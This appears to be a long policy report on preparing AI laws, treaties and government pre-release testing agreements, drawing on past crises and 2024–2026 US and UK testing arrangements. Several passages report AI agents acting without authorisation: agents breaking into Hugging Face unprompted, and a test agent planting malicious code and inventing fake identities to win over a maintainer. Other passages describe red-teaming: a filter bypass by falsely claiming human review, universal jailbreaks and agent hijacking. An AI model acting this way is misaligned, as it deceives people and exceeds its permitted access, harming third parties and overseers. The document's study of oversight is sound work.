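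Fast passage through a legislature is weaker evidence that preparation helped, because frightened legislators move quickly whether or not anyone has prepared. The British Parliament has rushed through laws to deal with terrorist attacks, a threatened economic collapse and legal loopholes. Drafts save time mainly before a bill is introduced, while operational preparation saves time after it passes. In October 2008, for example, the US Treasury was able to buy shares but not mortgages. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from other crises: emergencies speed up the use of existing mandates and procedures but rarely create them.

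Broad wording helped the Treasury but did damage in the PATRIOT Act. The Treasury changed its plan in public, watched by three oversight bodies, whereas the phone records programme ran for years on a secret interpretation of the law. Drafters cannot foresee every use of a law, so they need some broad wording, but they can require officials to disclose how they interpret it.

Speed reduced scrutiny in all three cases, though a draft already written could have increased it. The British government had years to show Parliament its influenza bill but never published it, and no committee examined it. Members of both Houses have since asked to see such drafts in advance, according to WiredGov's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Covid laws* and Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers (Constitution Committee Report)* (2022). The government replied only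 that it would "endeavour to provide opportunities", a phrase one peer in the Parallel Parliament debate found too weak.

Secrecy made sense for the bank plan because news of it could have started a run. It is much harder to defend for a pandemic bill, since publishing the bill would not make a pandemic more likely. A draft law on testing AI models is closer to the pandemic bill, so a government could debate it openly before dangerous capabilities arrive.

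### The drafts nobody sees

These cases are a biased sample. They are well known because a crisis came and officials used the drafts they already had. If Covid-19 had not appeared, the influenza bill would probably still be in a government file, and outsiders could not judge whether it had been worth writing.

Swagel's account describes some plans that went unused. In 2006 Treasury staff outlined responses to terrorist attacks, large power cuts, hedge fund losses, a foreign government's default and a disorderly move in the dollar, most of which they never needed. Even in the crisis they used only part of what they had prepared. The mortgage auctions were essentially ready by late October 2008, but Paulson cancelled them.

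A draft can be worth preparing even if it is never used. But without a count of unused drafts, three famous successes are weak evidence of how often a draft is worth its cost. Focusing on famous cases can also undercount successes, because some prepared texts succeed without an emergency and attract little notice, as the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases did in 2016. A government could get a fairer estimate by listing its own contingency drafts from the past thirty years, with the cost of each and whether anyone ever consulted it.

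## Drafting AI laws and treaties for later use

Britain's influenza bill needed heavy additions before it suited Covid-19. An AI bill will probably go out of date faster, because companies replace their leading models every few months. Anyone drafting one for later use has to work out which parts will still be right in three years.

### What to settle in advance

Drafters can settle a law's purpose, the body that runs it and the means of enforcing it early, because these should change little. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it opens with definitions and provisions on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body.

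A law can assign a job to a body that lacks the capacity to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that OpenAI offered to Washington. The institute says the framework's check on new models would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The framework also relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from nothing. The institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading companies. It adds that the other duties depend on liability for severe harm, which the framework covers in a single statement of principle.

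Numbers and technical definitions go out of date quickly, so a bill can leave them to a regulator. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a US bill has to explicitly give the regulator the power to set thresholds, and it should include a standard for choosing them. The bill should also include a starting figure, or the law will do nothing until the regulator acts.

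Small differences in wording can decide what a law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with state laws. The draft counted some events as critical safety incidents even if they caused no death, injury or property loss, which matters if AI agents break into a company's computers and nobody gets hurt. But it applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million, so a new company with billions from investors but no revenue would have been exempt, however dangerous its model.

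Drafting the bill in separable parts lets legislators pass one part without the others. The 269-page June draft drew on several existing bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its core, the oversight of frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

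Separating a draft's parts also helps when one is much less popular than the rest. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state AI laws made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act kept the oversight and narrowed the override. Parts of failed bills can also be reused. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) analysis found that after California's SB 1047 failed, bills in California, New York and Michigan all required published safety protocols, while state legislators had moved away from liability.

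A finished text also needs sponsors. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill containing a complete framework for regulating advanced AI, which Zvi Mowshowitz examines in his post *RTFB*. The bill never became law, and the centre closed the following year. The blogger gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that members of Congress tend to listen to people they already trust, often their own staff, so advocates who have spent years getting to know those staff are heard first. Sponsors may also have to reintroduce a bill, since any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

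Budget and constitutional questions are easier to settle when there is no crisis. Congress funds a new testing office separately from the law that creates it, so the draft should include an estimate of staff and costs. Companies may argue that a duty to publish safety reports violates free speech, or that inspections of their offices are unlawful searches. The Treasury's 2008 request, which included a clause barring court review, shows how badly such questions can be handled when legislators first see them during a panic.

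### How SB 1047's definition aged

The final version of California's SB 1047 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which came close to the leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, roughly one eighteenth of the bill's cost threshold.

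That figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, so developing V3 cost much more. But SB 1047 also counted only the cost of training computation, so the low figure is the relevant one.

The bill would have let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million threshold was fixed in the statute. A model had to meet both thresholds to be covered, so the agency could not have brought in a model like V3 by lowering the computing threshold alone.

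An earlier version of the bill handled cheaper training better. According to the forum post *Thoughts on SB 1047*, it also covered models that performed as well as a 10^26-operation model would have in 2024. This would have included new models trained more efficiently, but as that level of performance became cheap, the law would also have covered more and more ordinary models from small companies. Developers could have claimed an exemption for models that were unable to cause massive harm, but they would have had to complete paperwork for each one.

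Over time, a fixed cost threshold therefore covers too few models, while a fixed performance threshold covers too many. If the cost of training a model to a given level fell by two thirds a year, matching a model that cost $300 million to train would cost $100 million after one year and about $11 million after three. A cost threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering the same abilities.

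Nobody showed that V3 was dangerous, so it is not evidence that SB 1047 would have missed a catastrophe. The bill's threshold might still have caught the largest models, which are the most likely to show a new danger first, but it would have missed the cheaper models that followed with similar abilities. SB 53 replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. V3's published details imply that its training used about a thirtieth of that.

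A draft law meant to last could state its purpose in terms of what a model can do, start with a computing threshold for deciding which models it covers, and require the regulator to review that threshold every six months. It could also let the regulator add a particular model after testing it, whatever the model cost to train. Companies would then be less certain which models the law covers, so the bill should give them notice and a right of appeal.

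### Treaties on the shelf

Governments could prepare international agreements in a similar way. In their March 2026 paper for Chatham House, a London policy institute, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rivalry between the US and China makes binding AI rules nearly impossible for now, but that a crisis might change this. They want diplomats to be ready with "off-the-shelf" treaties that states have already discussed in detail but not signed.

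They set three conditions for such a treaty to work. First, negotiators must already have agreed on its scope, main obligations and wording, how countries would carry it out and, in general terms, how they would enforce it. Second, the rest must be adjustable, with components governments can match to the crisis and a procedure for later amendments. Third, the officials who implement the treaty must be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms, even if they also create new ones.

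In calm conditions, states can agree on a treaty's text without committing to it. Wilkinson and colleagues would leave the hardest questions, including who bears the costs and how far the treaty limits sovereignty, until states decide whether to bring it into force. This makes a draft much easier to finish, but it leaves the slowest part of the negotiation for the emergency, as the US Treasury did with its bank plan.

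Their precedent is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs replaced chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The US led work on an amendment to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty. The first proposals date from 2009, and the US had a full draft years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the draft with speeding up an agreement to protect the ozone layer, though the agreement mainly benefits the climate.

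### Does the Kigali precedent fit AI?

The Kigali Amendment had unusual advantages. It amended a treaty that every country had joined and that already had regular reporting, trade restrictions on non-members and a fund to help poorer countries comply. Governments could measure HFCs in tonnes, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. The timetable was also flexible. Rich countries began their cuts in 2019, most developing countries had until 2024 to stop increasing their use, and a few hot countries had until 2028.

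An AI treaty would have no parent agreement to build on, as the HFC amendment had in the Montreal Protocol. There is no agreed unit for measuring dangerous capability, and a company that gives up a powerful model has no harmless substitute that earns as much. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves say that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to a model's confidential parameters. The HFC amendment took seven years to get from first proposals to agreement, and an AI text that waited as long would need rewriting several times.

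Kigali also happened without a crisis, so it is weak evidence that a prepared treaty would succeed in one. The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 is a closer parallel. Within five months, states had adopted a convention requiring governments to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Negotiators built on guidelines on the subject that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. They also had an existing agency to work through and only a narrow duty to agree on.

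An AI version might require governments to warn one another when a model escapes its developer's control or when someone steals a model with dangerous capabilities. Governments would not need to inspect a model's parameters or agree on a worldwide threshold based on training costs. The treaty would not prevent accidents, and governments might hide embarrassing ones, as the Soviet Union at first did. But it is a much more plausible treaty to draft in advance than one limiting what companies may build.

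Some arrangements don't need a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could extend its crisis procedures to market shocks caused by AI. They also warn that Covid-19 led to few lasting international arrangements, partly because governments disputed its origins and blamed one another. The same might happen after an AI attack that nobody could trace with confidence.

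### What Congress had ready in July 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. The incident is the best test so far of whether prepared AI laws move quickly after a shock. Congress had plenty of material, and by mid-September its members had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported. The main steps towards a federal law were these:

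- 29 September 2025: Senators propose an AI Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a federal testing programme within 90 days, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The text on Congress.wiki gives officials 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan publish the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group finds it too weak.
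- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- 23 July: The FRONTIER Act reaches the House with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announces. Other members introduce an AI "kill switch" bill the same day, citing the break-in, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.
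- 14 September: Senate negotiators have a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, reports Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- 15 September: Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
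- 17 September: Eleven AI bills have cleared committee over the summer, but none has reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports.
- 23 September: Senator Bernie Sanders unveils a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, reports Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
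- 24 September: Other senators propose disclosure rules for certain AI companies, with the Federal Trade Commission as enforcer, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.
- 19 November: Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act while still seeking advice on its text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
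- 2 December: They release a discussion draft of the full text, as Targeted News Service records. The same week Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act.
- 4 December: The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, notes that no federal law requires companies to evaluate a model's risks before release.

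More than four months after the break-in, Congress had enacted none of the main proposals. The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and the 2008 bank rescue became law 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed. California, New York and Illinois had frontier AI laws by then, but California's and New York's predated the break-in.

Congress had a long draft before the break-in and a formal bill before the end of the month, so a lack of text was not the main obstacle. The FRONTIER Act was already in preparation, so the incident may have had little effect on when it appeared. Legislators probably lacked the fear that moved them in 2001 and 2008, since the agents killed nobody and caused no financial panic.

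The executive branch also acted first. By October the Trump administration was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models, under an unpublished framework. That may have made a new law seem less urgent.

Four months may also be too soon to judge, because prepared text can shape a law even when it doesn't make Congress act faster. After investigators discovered the SolarWinds hack in December 2020, Congress took until March 2022 to pass a law on reporting cyber incidents. According to gabsherm, that law drew heavily on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the hack became public.

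### How soon the three main bills would take effect

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) single out three serious proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals were at different stages of readiness on 4 December.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
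|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Revised version of the July bill | New Senate bill | Discussion draft, two days old |
| Main sponsors | Trahan; Obernolte has not joined the new version | Schiff | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What officials must prepare | A regulator and an evaluation system | The same, plus a licensing process | The same as FRONTIER, plus binding safety standards |

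The FRONTIER Act has had the longest public scrutiny. Because it sets no binding federal safety standards, it leaves officials the fewest rules to write and could probably take effect sooner than the others, but it would demand less. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. If this requirement took effect before the regulator had trained staff, officials would have to delay every model or approve some without proper review.

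The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three, and its sponsors published the text only 13 days after the outline. It would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Even if it became law on 3 January 2027, the first day of the next Congress, most of it would not apply until July 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the limits could take effect after that system exists.

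The sponsors have reduced the lead time by drafting the bills, but they have not shortened the 18-month wait. Congress could shorten it by paying CAISI now to recruit evaluators and write provisional standards, which would be useful under any of the three bills. Parts of an act can also take effect on different dates. A duty to report incidents could start before the evaluators are in place, because it needs little more than a secure office to receive the reports.

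### Who gains from a ready draft

Critics can object that shelf-ready laws favour whoever had the time and money to write them. In a crisis, legislators reach for a finished text and have little chance to ask whose interests it serves. gabsherm accepts most of this, arguing that existing proposals and relationships determine almost everything in crisis legislation, and counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. gabsherm proposes that safety advocates prepare their own texts, which would give legislators more drafts to choose from but still exclude groups without the time or money to write one.

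Authors and supporters tend to favour designs that suit them. OpenAI's proposed framework relied on private assessors and left liability vague. In endorsements collected by Capitol Releases, the head of Fathom, which favours a competitive market of independent verifiers, praised the FRONTIER Act, which relies on such verifiers. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Advocacy groups also draft bills that reflect their own positions. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would require independent testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

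Events since June suggest that drafters lose some control over a bill when other people have time to read it. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years. By July, the FRONTIER Act would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. By December, none of the three main bills would have overridden stronger state laws. Within days of *Politico* publishing Anthropic's draft bill, the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

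The basic design has been harder to change. The June draft included independent verifiers, and two of the three December bills still depend on them. A critic who wanted government testers instead would have had the best chance of winning the argument before June.

The objection is therefore strongest against a secret draft that legislators first see during an emergency. A legislature can reduce the danger by publishing drafts early, recording who proposed each important clause and asking its own lawyers to prepare a rival version. It could also set an early expiry date for any law it passes in a hurry. If it refused to prepare drafts, companies and advocacy groups would still write theirs, so the process would be no fairer.

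## Agreeing in advance on government testing of new models

The three main AI bills in Congress all depend on someone testing new models, and none is law. For now, American and British officials can examine models before release only because companies have agreed to let them. Negotiating that access and preparing secure computers takes a long time, so it helps to finish both before a worrying model exists.

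### What an agreement has to settle

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. If it has no testing agreement with the government, lawyers for the two sides could easily spend all of March negotiating one.

They need a rule for which models the agreement covers. "Major new models" is easy to agree on, but it lets the company decide whether an update is major. A capability threshold is tighter, though someone has to run a quick test on every model to see which cross it. They also have to decide how early testing starts. Testers who get the model on 25 March may still find a flaw, but the company will have little time to fix it before release.

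Testers need the model without its safeguards to measure what it can do, which is also what a thief would get. They need it with the safeguards on as well, to see how hard it is for an ordinary customer to get the same help.

The tests can themselves cause harm. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in 2026 Britain's AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. One AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to win over a maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. An agreement should therefore settle who can approve an internet connection and who pays for any harm outside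 the test environment.

A report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals, so the government and the company have to agree who sees the results and when. The testers could send the details to the company immediately, warn the agencies that defend computer networks, and publish a summary after the company fixes the safeguards.

The most awkward term to agree on is what the company must do after a bad test result. By late March it has promised the model to customers and will not want to delay it. A modest clause would require the company to fix the flaw, postpone the release or explain in writing why it is going ahead. Each side also needs a way to leave the agreement. A 60-day notice period, for example, would prevent a company from leaving the week before it releases a dangerous model.

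### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first US agreements on government testing of new models with the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

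Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the American and British institutes had already tested together, though they had access only for a "limited period", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept the agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the two older memoranda to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, but NIST did not say which terms had changed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson describing both partnerships as "ongoing".

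By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of models that were still unreleased, but the total also includes tests done after release, and NIST gave no breakdown. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. These terms cover access, safeguards and security fairly well, but NIST did not say what would happen after a bad result or how a company could withdraw from its agreement.

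### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom they choose with officials.

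The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offers five is still taking part. The period comes before the release to trusted partners, so officials may have longer before the public gets the model. But the threshold covers only cyber skills, so a model with alarming knowledge of biology and ordinary hacking ability would fall outside the order, and officials would have to test it under the centre's own agreements.

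The order expressly bars officials from using its testing provisions to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Congress could still create a licensing system by law.

Companies may feel pressure to join the testing even though it is voluntary. The order does not penalize developers for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that those who do could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. They also report that some commentators fear voluntary testing could lead to heavier regulation, while others consider it too weak for the threat.

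Outsiders have trouble judging who is right because they can't read the framework. An official confirmed that the White House finished it by the August deadline but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework is private but not classified, although the benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

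Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a company could train a model to do well or badly on them. The case for not telling the public what happens when a model fails the test seems weaker.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which relies on independent audits and internal controls. The title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the commitment has little or no legal force.

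### The centre's new name and reporting line

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

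The US AI testing centre formally remains in the Commerce Department. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two anonymous former officials said that the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

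The centre is small, with funding of $10 million a year, and has had little stable leadership. One director left within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. But in early December, NIST was seeking comments on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much an AI model increases what a person can do. The public can therefore still see some of the centre's methods, but it gets much less of the centre's findings.

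### Britain's institute and the evaluators inside companies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on voluntary cooperation, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In 2025, OpenAI gave the institute prototype safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep attacking.

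In autumn 2026 the companies began letting private evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

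| | US centre and the June order | AISI | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | In 2025, also prototype safeguards and design details | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners, under the order | Varies; several months in 2025 | Resident | Embedded |
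| Publication | Few recent test results | Publishes some results itself | METR decides, and Anthropic cannot veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over reports | Confidentiality terms | Terms not public | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

A resident evaluator can watch how a company uses a model months before release, which a 30-day preview does not allow. METR also has stronger rights to publish at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI, where a request for delay could hold back bad news until after a launch. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights than METR.

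Governments have resources that private evaluators mostly lack, including intelligence about real attackers and staff cleared to handle secrets. Private evaluators also work at the company's invitation. A government would be unwise to replace its own testers with them, but it could ask to see their unredacted reports.

### What early testing has changed

The best-documented case is OpenAI's work with AISI in 2025. From May, AISI tested the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons, looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat safeguards across many different requests. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tried again.

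AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI retrained some filters and closed gaps that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. Towards the end, AISI could defeat the whole system only with sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded.

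Anthropic had a similar experience when government testers got past an early filter by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing one vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They tested before and after release, and Anthropic did not say when it restructured the safeguards.

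These accounts are good evidence that early testing can improve a safeguard, although they come from the companies, which had reason to present the work as a success. AISI agreed with OpenAI that the safeguards had become much stronger. Neither company reported postponing or cancelling a release because of what government testers found. Ticong mentions that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a US government review, but gives no findings from that review, so it is unclear how much the review influenced the decision.

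### What 30 days is enough for

A month is long enough to measure many dangerous skills if the tests already exist. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through AISI's hardest simulated network in about five hours. Most of the work was building the network, which AISI had done before the model arrived. A government can prepare such tests in advance, but it will have to keep replacing them as models improve.

Strengthening safeguards takes longer. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week for roughly three months in 2025, which allowed for about twelve rounds of attack and repair. At that pace, 30 days would allow about four rounds. A trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work could take all 30 days, because testers must recruit participants and wait for the experiments to finish.

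Some flaws appear only after release, however long testers have had early access. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product, finding two new vulnerabilities. They looked useless to an attacker at first, but the team combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access was still useful, because the testers had learned from it how the system was built.

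The centre also has to be free of other work during the month. If six companies each submitted five models a year for the full 30 days, the centre would be testing an average of two or three models at a time, and more whenever rivals released models together. A centre with $10 million a year might manage the automated tests at that rate, but probably not several rounds of safeguard repair on each model.

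A 30-day window is therefore reasonable for checking whether a model has crossed a known danger threshold. It is too short for fixing weak safeguards, so a better agreement would let testers start testing the safeguards while the company is still building them and continue after release.

### How a testing agreement fails

When a company withdraws from testing, it releases a model that the usual testers have not examined. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The British government said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and neither side explained the decision. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but the same had been true of Mythos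 5, which AISI did test. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests after the incident with the fake identities.

Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get new models from either company. The break with OpenAI did not last. By December, AISI had published results on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off, which would normally require OpenAI's help. The published results do not show whether AISI had the models before their release.

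The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. If testers and companies had to publish a list of the models tested and the test dates, anyone could notice if a model was missing.

If an agreement's scope is too narrow, everyone can comply with it and harm can still come from models or activities it doesn't cover. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test, when no model was being released. A preview that begins 30 days before release does not let officials see such tests. A run of serious incidents outside the agreement's coverage is a sign that its scope is too narrow.

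It is harder for outsiders to tell when a company ignores test results, because they need to know both what the testers found and what the company did next. The successes of 2025 were easy cases, since repairing a filter takes a company little work and spares it embarrassment. Nobody has yet published a case in which testers found a problem that would take six months to fix and the company delayed the release. If testers keep reporting the same serious flaw in successive releases, the agreement has probably stopped working.

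A tester can also lose its independence, and the US centre now shows several possible signs of this: departures, no permanent head, fewer published results and a reporting line to the White House. None of these proves that anyone has altered a finding. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear officials will soften results to please the technology industry.

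The centre already has conflicting tasks, since it is supposed to find dangers in American models and also to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. One safeguard would be a law requiring it to send its full results to a congressional committee and the White House at the same time, and to publish a summary later. If someone changed a finding, staff could then show that they had.

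### Should testing be compulsory?

Voluntary agreements are quick to make and easy to change. The first two US memoranda were in force by August 2024, and the government rewrote them within two years without asking Congress. Voluntary agreements can also produce better testing. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for AISI and changed them as the results came in. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to write one that gets this kind of help from its engineers. Mandatory testing would also need more testers than CAISI has, as would the MONITOR Act's approval requirement.

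But a voluntary system works only for companies that want to take part. Meta was not among the five developers covered by the agreements announced in May. Companies can also leave when testing becomes inconvenient, which may be when a model is most dangerous. Anthropic's head called for mandatory third-party testing in June 2026, and three months later the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The two are compatible, since a mandate would also bind Anthropic's rivals and need not involve a foreign government. But the episode shows how little a government can rely on goodwill, even from a company that favours testing.

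Voluntary testing is more fragile when companies compete. Suppose testing delays a release by a month, which costs a company $100 million if its rivals release in the meantime but only $20 million if they wait too. Testing is worth $50 million to the company because it finds flaws early and pleases the government. The company therefore gains $30 million from testing if its rivals wait and loses $50 million if they don't, so one company's decision to stop testing can lead others to stop. A law requiring all of them to test would keep the cost of the delay at $20 million. The example leaves out the customers a company could win by releasing while its rivals wait, which would make skipping the tests more tempting.

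A domestic mandate would have less effect on foreign developers, especially those that publish open-weight models. The centre tests some of these models after release, as it did with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but by then nobody can recall them.

The arguments for voluntary terms are strongest on how to test, while the arguments for compulsion are strongest on whether a company must submit to testing at all. A government could therefore require every frontier developer to provide access, with a minimum period and a published list of completed tests, and leave the technical details to agreements it can revise every few months. If legislators think that goes too far today, they could make the duty take effect only once a developer releases a frontier model that it had refused to submit for testing. The government would still have to hire the testers in advance.

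## Designing emergency powers over AI systems

A testing agreement can help officials discover that a model is dangerous, but they need an emergency power to stop people from using it. In June 2026 the US government used one that Congress had written to control exports.

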